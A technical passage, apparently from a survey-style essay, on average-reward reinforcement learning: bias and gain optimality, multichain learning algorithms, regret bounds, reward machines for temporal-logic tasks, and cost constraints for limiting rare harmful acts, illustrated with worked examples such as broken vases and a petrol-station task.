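Dewanto and Gallagher illustrate the advantage over discounting with a two-state process from Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes*. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to the second state, where it receives −1 on every later step. The other action gives a reward of 5 and an even chance of staying in the first state. Every policy has a gain of −1, but always taking the second action has a bias of 12, while taking the first has a bias of 11. Under discounting, the second action is better only if γ is above 10/11.

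Computer arithmetic also sets an upper limit on γ. At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁸ both scores are near −100 million, and single-precision numbers, which have about seven significant digits, cannot represent a difference of 1 between them.

To estimate the slope of the bias without systematic error, the method needs each training run to last until the process has settled into its long-run pattern. That takes two steps in the running example but could take very many in a larger process. The method also assumes that every policy has a single recurrent class, which rules out any process with a Pit.

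Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, drop that assumption, though they optimise only the gain. For policies that give every action a positive probability, they prove that the slope of the gain has two parts:

$$\nabla g_\pi=\sum_{s\ \text{recurrent}}\sum_a d(s)\,\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)+\sum_{s\ \text{transient}}\sum_a \delta(s)\,\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,G(s,a).$$

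Here d(s) is the long-run share of steps spent in s, and δ(s) is the expected number of visits to a transient state s. Q(s, a) measures the rewards that follow action a, relative to the gain. G(s, a) is only the gain the agent eventually reaches after taking a.

One-step rewards therefore enter the first sum but not the second. In the earlier example, the upper route has a 1% risk of Pit, while the lower route is safe but loses a billion in reward. At Start, G is 0.99 for the upper route and 1 for the lower. The slope with respect to p is −0.01 times the expected number of visits to Start. This doesn't include the billion, so training moves the policy towards the lower route.

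Lee and Ryu's optimality guarantees compare an algorithm with the best gain that such fully random policies can approach, which may be well below the true optimum. In the two-state process where staying gives a reward of 1 and leaving is permanent, every policy with some chance of leaving has a gain of 0. An algorithm could therefore meet the guarantee perfectly and still average 1 less reward per step than the best policy.

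### What finite data can settle

Boone and Tuynman ask whether an agent can learn policies that meet the finer criteria. In their two-room example, the reward per step is 2 in room 1 and 2 + θ in room 2, with a single reward of 3 for moving from room 2 to room 1. If θ is exactly 0, an agent that adopts the best policy for its estimated model will wrongly settle in room 2 about half the time, however much data it collects, because its estimate of θ is above 0 about half the time.

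Their algorithm, HOPE, avoids this by treating near-ties as ties. It samples actions at random, builds an estimated model, and ignores differences smaller than t^(−1/4) after t steps. Sampling errors shrink faster, roughly as t^(−1/2). After a million steps the tolerance is about 0.03 while the typical error in θ is around 0.002, so a true tie is almost always treated as a tie. Any real difference eventually exceeds the shrinking tolerance. Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero for every criterion in Veinott's sequence.

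The tolerance shrinks so slowly that, if θ is really 0.001, it takes about a trillion steps to fall below the difference. Until then, HOPE will tend to recommend room 1, which has the lower gain. A designer who cares about early reward might not mind this error.

A harder question is whether a learning algorithm can determine when to stop. For communicating processes, where exploration cannot trap the agent, Boone and Tuynman look for a rule that stops after finitely many steps and returns an optimal policy, with a probability of error no higher than a limit the designer chooses, such as 1%. Such a rule exists exactly when the process has a single Bellman-optimal policy, meaning a policy whose own gain and bias satisfy the two optimality equations. The condition is the same whether the goal is gain, bias or Blackwell optimality.

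Having only one bias-optimal policy does not guarantee that a valid stopping rule will halt. With θ = 0 in the two rooms, settling in room 1 is the only bias-optimal policy, but settling in room 2 also satisfies both equations. No amount of data will rule out a tiny positive θ, so no valid rule is guaranteed to halt in this case.

The two-route example is easier. If we add a road from Home back to Start, with a reward of 1 like any other step at Home, the process becomes communicating. Taking the upper route and then staying at Home is then the only Bellman-optimal policy. The lower route leads to the same gain but fails the second equation by 100, which is too large a difference for small errors in the estimates to hide. An agent can therefore become as confident as the designer likes that the upper route is better. Reaching such confidence takes a lot of data when permanent rewards differ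 only slightly, and can be impossible when they are exactly equal.

This kind of result concerns the policy the algorithm recommends at the end. HOPE chooses at random while learning, so it takes the lower route on about half of its visits to Start and loses 100 each time.

### Choosing a region and getting there

Yu and Heidt present algorithms for multichain processes, where different regions can have different gains. The algorithms start with a list of the possible transitions, without their probabilities, and use a method developed by John Bather to split the states into regions where an agent could stay for ever and states it can only pass through.

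The splitting proceeds in levels. It first finds the groups of mutually reachable states that no action leads out of, then sets aside the states from which every policy ends up in one of those groups. It then deletes every action that might lead out of the remaining states and repeats the search among them. Groups found at later levels have exits, but the agent can choose never to use them.

One of Yu and Heidt's examples has three rooms in a circle and a one-way door from room 1 to a final state. Walking around the circle gives a reward of 2 per lap, or 2/3 per step, and the final state gives 1 per step. The final state is a first-level region, and the three rooms form a second-level region.

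The base algorithm learns the best gain within each region and then solves a simplified problem in which each region is a single state. In each state, the agent can stop and collect the region's gain as a one-time reward, or leave by one of the exits. All other rewards are zero. In the example, stopping in the circle is worth 2/3 and leaving is worth 1, so the learned policy leaves through room 1. Yu and Heidt prove that with probability 1 the algorithm's policy becomes gain-optimal after finitely many updates and remains so.

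Setting the other rewards to zero is harmless for gain, but it discards every early penalty. Suppose the agent starts in room 2, where a shortcut leads directly to room 1 with a penalty of K, which can be arbitrarily large, and a longer way through room 3 earns 2. The algorithm's route planner picks the fastest way to the exit, so it takes the shortcut. The longer way collects K + 2 more before the agent leaves, or K + 1 more after accounting for reaching the final state one step later.

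Better route planning would not solve the whole problem. In a second example, the agent can stay in its current state or leave for another, and the reward in both states is 0 per step. Leaving also gives a one-time reward of +1 in one version of the example and −1 in the other. Both versions produce the same simplified problem, in which staying and leaving each have a value of 0, so the algorithm can't use that problem to determine whether to leave.

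### Two algorithms that put the early rewards back

Yu and Heidt's second algorithm approximately solves the second optimality equation, which contains the one-step rewards. It sorts regions by whether staying is better for gain, leaving is better, or the two are nearly equal. As with HOPE, deciding whether they are nearly equal requires a tolerance. The algorithm uses one threshold for adding an action or region to a category and another for keeping it there, because with a single threshold, an estimate that hovers around it could keep changing the classification forever. If the tolerance is small enough, the policy eventually becomes gain-optimal.

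Solving both equations does not guarantee the best bias, as the example of the two rooms with θ = 0 shows. The third algorithm therefore subtracts the estimated gain from every reward and runs discounted Q-learning with a discount factor close to 1. After the subtraction, the discounted totals stay bounded as the discount factor approaches 1, and they converge to the optimal bias. The algorithm keeps the actions whose totals are nearly the best, then runs the base algorithm again with a new reward equal to minus the estimated bias of the current state.

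The two rooms show why this sign works. When θ = 0, the optimal bias is 0 from room 1 and 1 from room 2, where the agent can still collect the 3 for leaving. In room 2, staying and leaving both satisfy the bias equation, so the algorithm can't use that equation alone to choose between them. Under the new reward, staying in room 2 averages −1 per step and settling in room 1 averages 0, so the algorithm chooses to leave room 2 and collect the 3. An agent that stays in a state of high bias is putting off a gain, and the new reward penalizes every step of delay.

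Yu and Heidt tested the algorithms on 100 randomly generated processes with between 20 and 147 states. In 77 of them, the best achievable gain depended on the starting state. The generator deliberately included regions where staying and leaving gave equal gains but different early rewards, with an average of about four per process. For each algorithm, they measured the share of starting states from which its policy came within 0.01 of the best gain. They also measured the expected reward that the final policy collected before entering a recurrent class, after 750,000 iterations of the algorithm.

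| Algorithm | States with the best gain | Reward before settling |
|---|---|---|
| Base | About 96%, the highest | Much the lowest |
| Second, which solves the second equation | Lowest of the three | Highest |
| Third, which aims at the best bias | Slightly below the base algorithm | Close to the second algorithm and to a bias-optimal policy |

The results for individual processes followed the same pattern, with large early losses under the base algorithm. The third algorithm looks like the best compromise, since it gives up only a little gain to avoid most of the early loss. However, reward before settling is an imperfect substitute for bias because it doesn't subtract the gain. A policy can therefore score well by staying somewhere with modest positive rewards before moving to a better region.

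The test also did not measure the reward lost during learning. The algorithms updated every action in every state in turn, which is possible with a simulator. An agent learning in the world would have to visit those states and would lose reward when it made mistakes.

### How much loss an optimal gain allows

Regret measures that cost. It is the reward a learning agent has lost so far, compared with earning the optimal gain at every step:

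$$R(N)=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big(g^*(s_0)-r_t\big).$$

In the running example, an agent that takes the upper route has a regret of 2 from the second step onwards, and one that takes the lower route has a regret of 102. Regret therefore includes the full amount of a one-off penalty. But an agent reaches the optimal gain whenever its expected regret divided by N tends to zero, even if the expected regret itself grows without limit.

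Standard guarantees for learning algorithms allow regret to grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps, as long as the process is at least weakly communicating. Ignoring constants, that is a loss of up to 1,000 in the first million steps and a million in the first trillion. Losses grow at the same rate for an agent that breaks a vase on every square-numbered step. The bound is for the worst case, and losses may grow more slowly in a particular process, but an agent that has to keep exploring will continue to incur them.

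*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) studies how bad this can get when a designer has a set of candidate processes and does not know which is the real one. The benchmark α* is the best gain achievable in the least favourable candidate. In each candidate, a policy's expected running total of reward minus α* has a lowest level that it keeps returning to. The policy's transient value is the smallest of these levels across the candidates. With only one candidate and the original two routes, the transient values are the biases, −2 and −102.

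Wang and Si prove in Proposition 4.1 that extra early reward is limited. No policy's transient value can exceed the gap between the most and least favourable starting states, measured by their relative values under the worst candidate. Early losses have no such limit, even for a policy with the optimal gain. An example with one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, proves this. The policy takes the good action most of the time, but takes a block of bad actions before each of a series of milestones. By the nth milestone, bad actions make up 1/n of all steps. As with the ever-rarer broken vases, the gain is still 1 although the number of bad actions grows without bound.

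With milestones at 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the losses compare with square-root growth as follows.

| Steps | Loss at a square-root rate | Loss per step | Loss under the milestone policy | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.032 | 333 | 0.333 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 166,666 | 0.167 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 0.000001 | 83 billion | 0.083 |

The milestones can also be spaced so that a policy fails any weaker standard. For any rate of growth slower than N, some policy with the optimal gain will repeatedly lose more than any fixed multiple of that rate. This requires an agent that keeps changing its behaviour, as learning agents do.

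### Keeping the loss bounded

Assuming that every candidate process is weakly communicating, Wang and Si also construct a policy whose transient value stays above a fixed level, of the same order as the gap between the best and worst starting states. The agent first follows the best stationary policy for the worst candidate and tests at every step whether the observed transitions fit that candidate. If they stop fitting, it switches to an ordinary learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage. Later stages are longer.

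The test compares two probabilities of the observed transitions, one averaged over many alternative processes and the other under the worst candidate. The agent rejects the worst candidate when the first probability is at least 1/ρ times the second. If the worst candidate is correct, the chance of ever rejecting it is at most ρ. If it is wrong in the states the agent keeps visiting, the expected time to rejection grows only in proportion to log(1/ρ).

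Because of the logarithm, the designer can make false alarms much rarer without greatly slowing the detection of wrong candidates. With rewards between 0 and 1, a false alarm in a stage of a million steps loses at most a million in reward, so at ρ = 10⁻¹² the expected loss from false alarms in that stage is at most a millionth. Lowering ρ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only about doubles the time the test needs to detect a wrong candidate. By making false alarms rarer as the stages get longer, the designer can keep the total expected loss from them finite over the whole run.

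The loss can stay bounded despite the need for endless exploration because it is measured against what the designer could have been sure of. If the real process is the worst candidate, the agent already has a good policy for it and has little to learn. If the real process is better, the learning algorithm's regret may still grow as the square root of N, but its surplus over α* grows in proportion to N and eventually outweighs the regret. An agent in a favourable world may still lose an unlimited amount compared with the best it could have done there.

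### A choice the agent faces only once

All these learning guarantees require that the agent be able to use what it learns. Wang and Si give a three-state example where it can't. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to a state that it can never leave and that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads to a state that it can never leave and that gives 0. The agent could be in either of two processes, which differ only in which action leads to which state, and it has no evidence about which process is the real one.

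Suppose the agent takes the first action with probability q. Its expected long-run loss per step is 1 − q in one candidate and q in the other, so in at least one of them it loses 1/2 or more per step. After the first step the agent knows which action was right, but it never returns to the fork. No learning algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss within a single run, so worst-case regret grows in proportion to N.

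Weak communication excludes this example because it rules out permanent traps, but it doesn't make the first choice any easier. Suppose both actions lead to Home, one through Upper and the other through Lower, with the penalty of 100 for passing through Lower, and the agent doesn't know which action is which. Every policy now has a gain of 1 and its regret per step tends to zero, so it meets the usual standard for successful learning without learning anything. The lowest expected regret a policy can guarantee, whichever action leads to Lower, is 52, which it achieves by tossing a coin. This is the 2 steps that either route takes plus half of the penalty.

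The difficulty would disappear if a designer could return the agent to Start or train it in an accurate simulator, because the agent would then face the fork many times. In a single run, the agent can do better than a coin flip only if it gets outside information, such as a warning or an answer to a request for help.

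## Can a reward with memory make a one-off choice count?

So far, the reward at each step has depended only on the current state, the action and the next state. A designer can also let it depend on earlier events. If the agent takes the lower route, every later step at Home can give slightly less reward, so a single choice permanently lowers the average.

### A flag on the lower route

The usual tool is a reward machine, a reward function with a finite memory of what has happened so far. It has a finite set of memory states and two rules. Write u_t for the memory state at step t. Then

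$$u_{t+1}=\delta_u(u_t,s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),\qquad r_t=\delta_r(u_t,s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The first rule updates the memory after each move, and the second gives the reward. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with only one memory state.

The reward needs two memory states to distinguish the routes. We can picture them as a flag that starts down and stays up once the agent moves from Start to Lower. The reward at Home is 1 per step while the flag is down and 0.9 while it is up. The lower route's rewards become −100, 0, 0.9, 0.9, ..., so its gain is 0.9, while the upper route's gain is still 1. After N steps, the lower route is behind by 100 + 0.1(N − 2), which tends to 0.1 when divided by N. The −100 still has no effect on the gain, so the flag would separate the routes just as well without it.

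This does not contradict Subramani and colleagues' theorem, which assumes rewards without memory. *Reward Machines* (2020) shows that a reward machine is equivalent to an ordinary reward function over a larger state space, whose states each pair an environment state with a memory state. In this larger space, Home becomes two recurrent classes, one with the flag down and one with the flag up, and the choice at Start determines which the agent enters.

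### Visiting a petrol station exactly once

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which an autonomous car has to visit a petrol station exactly once, to save time and fuel. The model has two states, the road and the station. On the road, the car can stay there or drive to the station, and from the station it drives back to the road.

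Their Proposition 4 is that no reward function without memory works here. Let r be the reward for staying on the road for one step. A car that completes the task stays on the road for some number of steps, visits the station, and then stays on the road forever, so its gain is r. A car that never visits the station also has a gain of r. If the first car's policy is optimal, so is the second's, but the second car fails the task. Knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help, because this example is deterministic.

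Raising the reward for a visit doesn't help either. If the trip to the station gives a reward of v and the trip back gives w, a car that shuttles back and forth has a gain of (v + w)/2. If this is above r, the best policy visits the station endlessly, and if it is below r, never visiting is among the best policies.

The reward machine that solves the task has three memory states, for no visits, one visit, and more than one. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is one and 0 otherwise.

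| What the car does | Gain |
|---|---|
| Never visits | 0 |
| Visits once, on the first step | 1 |
| Visits once, after a trillion steps | 1 |
| Visits twice, then stays on the road | 0 |
| Visits once with probability 0.7, otherwise never | 0.7 |

The gain now equals the probability that the car completes the task.

The car's policy needs the count too. Suppose the policy uses only the car's position and drives to the station with probability α at each step on the road. The gain is then 0 for every α, because the car never visits if α is 0, and if α is above 0 it keeps going back and the count passes one. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alur, Bansal and colleagues therefore have the policy track the machine's memory state and act on it.

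### From one task to a whole class

Linear temporal logic, the formal language for statements about whole runs, can express the petrol task. If p means that the car visits the station, the formula is

$$(\neg p)\;\mathcal{U}\;(p\wedge\bigcirc\Box\neg p),$$

or in words: no visit until a visit that no other visit ever follows.

Le and colleagues cover a wider class, the omega-regular tasks. Each step of a run has a label listing which relevant facts hold, so the run produces an infinite sequence of labels. A task is omega-regular if a finite automaton can recognise the successful sequences. The automaton changes state as it reads the labels, and whether it accepts a sequence depends only on which states it visits infinitely often. The task "p holds at every second step, whatever happens in between" is omega-regular, but no formula of linear temporal logic expresses it.

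Their Theorem 12 states that every omega-regular task has a reward machine for which all gain-optimal policies also maximise the probability of completing the task. A procedure builds the machine from the states, actions, labels and automaton, without using the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues had posed as an open problem whether such a translation from temporal logic exists.

The construction is easiest to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The procedure pairs each environment state with each automaton state. It then looks for groups of pairs where taking one prescribed action in each pair keeps the agent in the group forever and completes the task. With probability 1, any run that completes the task reaches such a group. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step inside a group, but if the agent departs from the prescribed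 action, the reward is 0 from then on.

The prescribed actions prevent the agent from earning the reward without doing the task. Suppose the task is to visit room 2 infinitely often, and an agent in room 1 can either stay there or go to room 2 and come back. The two rooms form a region where the agent can complete the task. If every step in that region gave a reward of 1, an agent could stay in room 1 forever and get the best possible gain without ever visiting room 2.

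When the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine also stores every transition that has occurred. It works out the groups from this record and revises them as the record grows. An agent that has stopped earning reward can start earning it again if it discovers a new transition. However, storing the record can make the machine very large. With 40 possible transitions, there are 2⁴⁰ possible records, or about a trillion. If the designer knows the possible transitions, the machine can be about as small as the automaton.

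Le and colleagues prove that a policy's gain never exceeds its probability of completing the task, and that the best gain equals the best probability. A policy within 0.01 of the best gain is therefore within 0.01 of the best probability. However, the machine's reward can rank policies badly when their gain is below the best. For example, an agent that repeatedly waits one step in room 1 and then visits room 2 is certain to complete the task. But because it departs from the prescribed action, its gain is 0, the same as that of an agent that never leaves room 1. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that policies are ranked correctly, which matters if training stops short of the optimum.

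### Machines that receive only labels

A designer might want one machine for many environments, with rules that depend only on the labels. Alur and colleagues prove that this is impossible for some tasks, such as "b holds infinitely often".

Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 whenever b holds and 0 otherwise. One route leads with probability 0.99 to a place where b always holds, and otherwise to a dead end where it never does. The other route always leads to a place where b holds at every tenth step. The gains are 0.99 and 0.1, but only the second route is sure to complete the task. A machine that keeps giving the reward for ten steps after each b would rank these two routes correctly, but it would fail if b held only at every thousandth step. The proof shows that every finite machine fails in this way once b is rare enough. Le and colleagues' machine avoids this failure because it also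 receives the states and the procedure builds it for one particular set of them.

This negative result doesn't affect the flag. Alur and colleagues also prove that labels are enough for tasks of the form "reach X at some point" and "never do X". The machine gives a reward of 1 per step once the agent has reached X in the first case, and until the agent does X in the second. "Never take the lower route" has the second form. Counting visits to a petrol station also needs only labels.

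Discounted reward cannot in general express the objective "reach X", however much memory the reward function has, because it gives late success little weight. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 on arrival, with γ = 0.99, and can choose between a sure route that takes 100 steps and a one-step gamble that succeeds with probability 0.9. The sure route scores about 0.37 and the gamble about 0.89, so the gamble ranks higher even though it is less likely to reach X. If a reward machine instead gives 1 per step after arrival, the limit-average rewards are 1 for the sure route and 0.9 for the gamble, which is the correct ranking. Limit-average reward suits "reach X" because neither depends on how long the agent takes to arrive.

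### Learning with a reward machine

Le and colleagues also give a learning algorithm. In round k, it looks for a policy that scores within 1/k of the best possible on a discounted problem with discount factor 1 − 1/k, and it fails with probability at most 1/k². These probabilities add up to less than 1.65, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every policy the algorithm returns is optimal.

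Nobody can bound that round in advance. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has a "probably approximately correct" guarantee for tasks of the form "never do X". With such a guarantee, one could calculate a limit on how often the algorithm returns a bad policy from the size of the problem and the desired accuracy alone. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons at every step and must never set off an alarm. One button is safe, and each press of the other sets off the alarm with probability one in a million. If the agent presses the bad button a thousand times, there is a 99.9% chance that the alarm won't go off, but if it keeps pressing that button forever, the alarm is certain to go off eventually. However many trials the designer chooses, the probability of an alarm could be so small that the trials don't reveal the danger.

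The same problem arises when checking a finished policy. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies how to certify from samples that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1. In its example, the agent's progress depends on a single transition with probability ε. To be right 95% of the time, any method needs at least log 0.05 / log(1 − ε) samples, which is about three million when ε is one in a million. A guarantee becomes possible if the designer knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities.

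In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) guess that bound instead. At every stage, their algorithm halves its guess, its error tolerance and its permitted chance of failure. With probability 1, it returns only optimal policies from some stage onwards. That stage depends on the smallest transition probability and on the gap between the best policies and the next best. Both are unknown, so a user can't tell when the algorithm has reached that stage. Palasamudram and colleagues criticise Le and colleagues for proving only that the values converge. This is unfair, since Le and colleagues also state in their theorem that the policies themselves become optimal after finitely many rounds. The 2026 paper adds an account of how the time this takes depends on features of the environment, and experiments in which optimal policies appear quickly.

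These algorithms can send the agent back to its starting state. In a single run, the flag makes an early mistake far more harmful. If the agent doesn't know which route is which and tosses a coin, it now loses an expected 0.05 on every later step on top of the one-time penalty, and nothing it learns afterwards can clear the flag. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) derives finite-time regret bounds for average-reward learning with reward machines, but no algorithm can make the regret per step go to zero at a fork like this one. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) counts regret by episode, so a mistake adds at most 1 to the total. Its guarantee still allows infinitely many bad episodes, as long as they become rare.

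*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn without restarts by limiting the tasks to those in which a successful run stays successful whatever finite history precedes it. "Visit the station infinitely often" meets this requirement, but "visit it exactly once" does not, because an earlier visit would spoil it. "Never take the lower route" also fails the requirement.

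Their learning algorithm also relies on the communicating property, which memory can destroy. They therefore add an action that returns the memory to its starting state for a large penalty. This is harmless for their tasks, where the past doesn't matter. But it would defeat the purpose of the flag, because the agent could take the lower route, incur the penalty once to lower the flag, and have a gain of 1 again.

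### Choosing the deduction

The flag lowers the reward at Home by 0.1 per step, but a one-off loss of 100 doesn't determine that number. A deduction of 0.1 adds up to 100 after 1,000 steps and to 100,000 after a million. If the designer expects a million steps, 0.0001 per step gives the right total, but then the run is finite and an ordinary sum of rewards would work. Under discounted reward with γ = 0.999, losing 0.1 on every step is equivalent to losing 100 once, so a designer who chooses 0.1 has in effect chosen that discount factor for this one act.

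The size of the deduction matters when the routes also differ in some other permanent way. If the lower route leads to a room worth 1.2 per step instead of 1, the agent takes it, because 1.1 after the deduction is still more than 1. If the rooms are worth the same but the upper route carries a 9% risk of Pit, the upper route's gain is 0.91, against 0.9 for the lower route. The agent therefore accepts a 9% chance of permanent ruin to avoid a single loss of 100. Reducing the deduction to 0.001 lowers the risk the agent will accept to below 0.1%, but then an extra 0.002 per step is enough to make it take the lower route.

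Kazemi and colleagues avoid such an exchange rate by maximising average reward only among the policies most likely to complete the task. Their method doesn't cover the flag, because it applies only to tasks that no finite history can cause to fail.

### Further acts, expiry and random policies

Once the flag is up, it can't deter anything more. Suppose that breaking a vase at Home brings an immediate penalty of 100 and raises a flag that lowers the reward there from 1 to 0.9. An agent that has broken one vase has a gain of 0.9, and its gain stays the same if it goes on to break vases at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on.

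The machine can count further, perhaps deducting 0.1 for each of the first ten vases, but it then deducts nothing for the eleventh. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) notes that a designer can build a reward machine for any one fixed count, but that open-ended counting needs a richer kind of memory. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters that can grow without limit. According to *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), such counters can make learning much less efficient, and a single stack is a more modest alternative.

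Unlimited counting also creates infinitely many pairs of environment state and count, so the theorems about finite processes no longer apply. If each vase lowers the reward by another 0.1, the rewards have no lower bound. Halving the deduction each time, to 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, keeps them bounded, but the tenth vase then lowers the reward by only about 0.0002 per step, and all the later ones together lower it by no more than that.

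Letting the flag expire would restore the deterrent but bring back the original problem. If the flag comes down after 1,000 steps, the deductions for one broken vase total 100, and a finite loss doesn't change the limit average. The designer therefore has to choose between a permanent flag and one that has no effect on the average for a single act.

A permanent flag can also fail during training, because it brings back the jump in the gain at a probability of exactly 0. If a randomised policy has any positive probability per step of breaking a vase while the flag is down, the flag is certain to go up eventually. Reducing that probability doesn't raise the gain unless it reaches 0, so the gain doesn't guide an algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps towards reducing it. The two routes avoid this problem because the agent passes through Start only once. If it takes the upper route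 with probability p, its gain is 0.9 + 0.1p, which rises steadily with p.

The flag also does not make the timing of the act matter. An agent has a gain of 0.9 whether it breaks its first vase on the first step or after a trillion steps.

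## What does this mean for penalties and limits on rare harmful acts?

Suppose a designer wants the agent at Home to rarely or never break a vase. Breaking one is recoverable, so under limit-average reward an agent that breaks one vase scores the same as one that breaks none, however large the penalty. Safe reinforcement learning researchers often leave the reward unchanged and set a limit on harm instead. This can work better than a penalty, but not if the limit applies to the long-run average.

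### A limit on average cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent looks for the highest reward among the policies whose cost stays within a limit. Let the cost c_t be 1 if the agent breaks a vase at step t and 0 otherwise. In the average-reward version, the strictest possible limit is

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}c_t\right]\le 0.$$

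An agent that breaks a thousand vases and then stops has an average cost of 1,000/N after N steps. This goes to 0, so the agent meets the limit. An agent that breaks vases at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever also meets it.

A result in Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, helps explain why the limit does no better than a penalty. For weakly communicating processes, the best gain that stationary policies can approach under a limit b equals

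$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\sup_{\pi}\;\big[\,g_\pi-\lambda(\bar c_\pi-b)\,\big],$$

where c̄_π is the policy's long-run average cost. The number λ acts as a penalty per unit of average cost. A single broken vase adds nothing to the average cost, so it adds nothing to the penalty either, whatever λ is. Whether the equality also holds for multichain processes is still open.

A learning agent will sometimes exceed the limit, so researchers also bound the total excess, the sum of cost minus limit over all steps so far. Yu, Baek and Lee's algorithm keeps it to roughly N^(2/3) after N steps. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) lowers this to roughly √N for finite processes. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the two bounds are 10,000 and 1,000 after a million steps. No algorithm that also keeps its loss of reward to roughly √N can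 do much better.

Both algorithms assume that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. No policy can do this when the limit is zero, because costs are never negative, so the designer has to loosen the limit, say to one broken vase per thousand steps. Steps without a broken vase then offset steps with one, so an agent can break 1,000 vases in a million steps and have a total excess of zero.

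The algorithm with the √N bound adds the running excess z to the agent's state. If z′ is the excess after the step, the agent's reward becomes r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′), where Φ is zero for negative z and rises for positive z with a slope of at most Λ. Breaking a vase therefore brings no penalty if the excess stays at or below zero, and a penalty of at most Λ otherwise. Earlier work by Sootla and colleagues also tracks the remaining budget, but sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent exceeds it, which rules out any excess instead of only discouraging it.

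### Limits on totals, single steps and whole runs

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of limit. For broken vases, three of the main options are:

- a limit on the expected total, E[c_0 + c_1 + ...];
- a limit on the expected cost of every single step, E[c_t];
- a limit on the chance that the agent ever breaks a vase.

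If the limit is zero, all three rule out the same policies. An expected total of zero means the chance of a broken vase is zero at every step, and so over the whole run. A zero limit on the long-run average still allows broken vases. The other three differ from each other when the designer tolerates a small amount of harm.

| What the agent does | Long-run average cost | Expected total | Highest expected cost of any step | Chance of any broken vase |
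|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks no vases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks exactly one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Takes one gamble, with a 1% chance of breaking 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Breaks one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, ... | 0 | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| Breaks one with probability one in a million at every step | 0.000001 | infinite | 0.000001 | 1 |

A limit of one in a million on the chance of breaking a vase at each step permits the last policy, although that policy is certain to break a vase eventually. A 1% limit on the chance of ever breaking a vase permits the gamble, although the gamble breaks ten vases on average. A limit of one on the expected total number of broken vases rules out the gamble but still lets the agent break one vase for certain.

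A limit on the expected total also limits the chance of any broken vase, because

$$\Pr(\text{any broken vase})\le\sum_t\Pr(c_t=1)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

An expected total of at most 0.01 therefore guarantees a chance of at most 1%. Wachi and colleagues point out that this limit is stricter than necessary. It would rule out the gamble, whose chance is exactly 1%. The guarantee also holds only if the total is undiscounted. At a discount factor of 0.99, a vase broken at step 1,000 adds only about 0.00004 to the total, so the agent could break it then with certainty and stay within the limit.

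Many algorithms limit the expected total harm because it has the same form as the reward, but the harm can then vary greatly from run to run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which going left earns 1 and causes 1 unit of damage, and going right ends the damage. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 each time is also optimal. That policy does no damage in 17% of runs, but more than 10 units in 13%. Wachi and colleagues note that limits that must hold with probability 1 usually give more safety and less reward.

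Another approach is to average the chance of being safe over the steps of a run. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that a high average is necessary for a safe run but not sufficient. An agent that is certain to break one vase in 1,000 steps is safe on 99.9% of them. To keep the chance of any broken vase below δ over N steps, the designer can limit the average cost to δ/N, since the expected total is then at most δ. For a 1% chance over a million steps, the limit is 10⁻⁸. The limit shrinks to zero as N grows, but in an unending run even an average of exactly zero doesn't rule out harm, because the cost of a thousand broken vases still averages to zero.

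Designers can also limit the chance of harm directly, by scoring each whole run as safe or unsafe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) does this over a fixed number of steps and uses the method to train a humanoid robot and a small drone. To estimate the chance to within ε, the paper's guarantee requires at least 2 log(4/η)/ε² runs for each policy update, where η is the permitted probability of error. With η = 0.001, that is about 166,000 runs for ε = 0.01 and about 17 trillion for ε = 0.000001. The robot experiments do not meet all of the theory's assumptions.

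Researchers have studied such limits much less for unending runs. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes computing a policy without overly cautious approximations as an open problem. Like the flag in a reward machine, such a limit also has no effect after the first vase breaks, because the run already counts as a failure.

### When good average behaviour is enough

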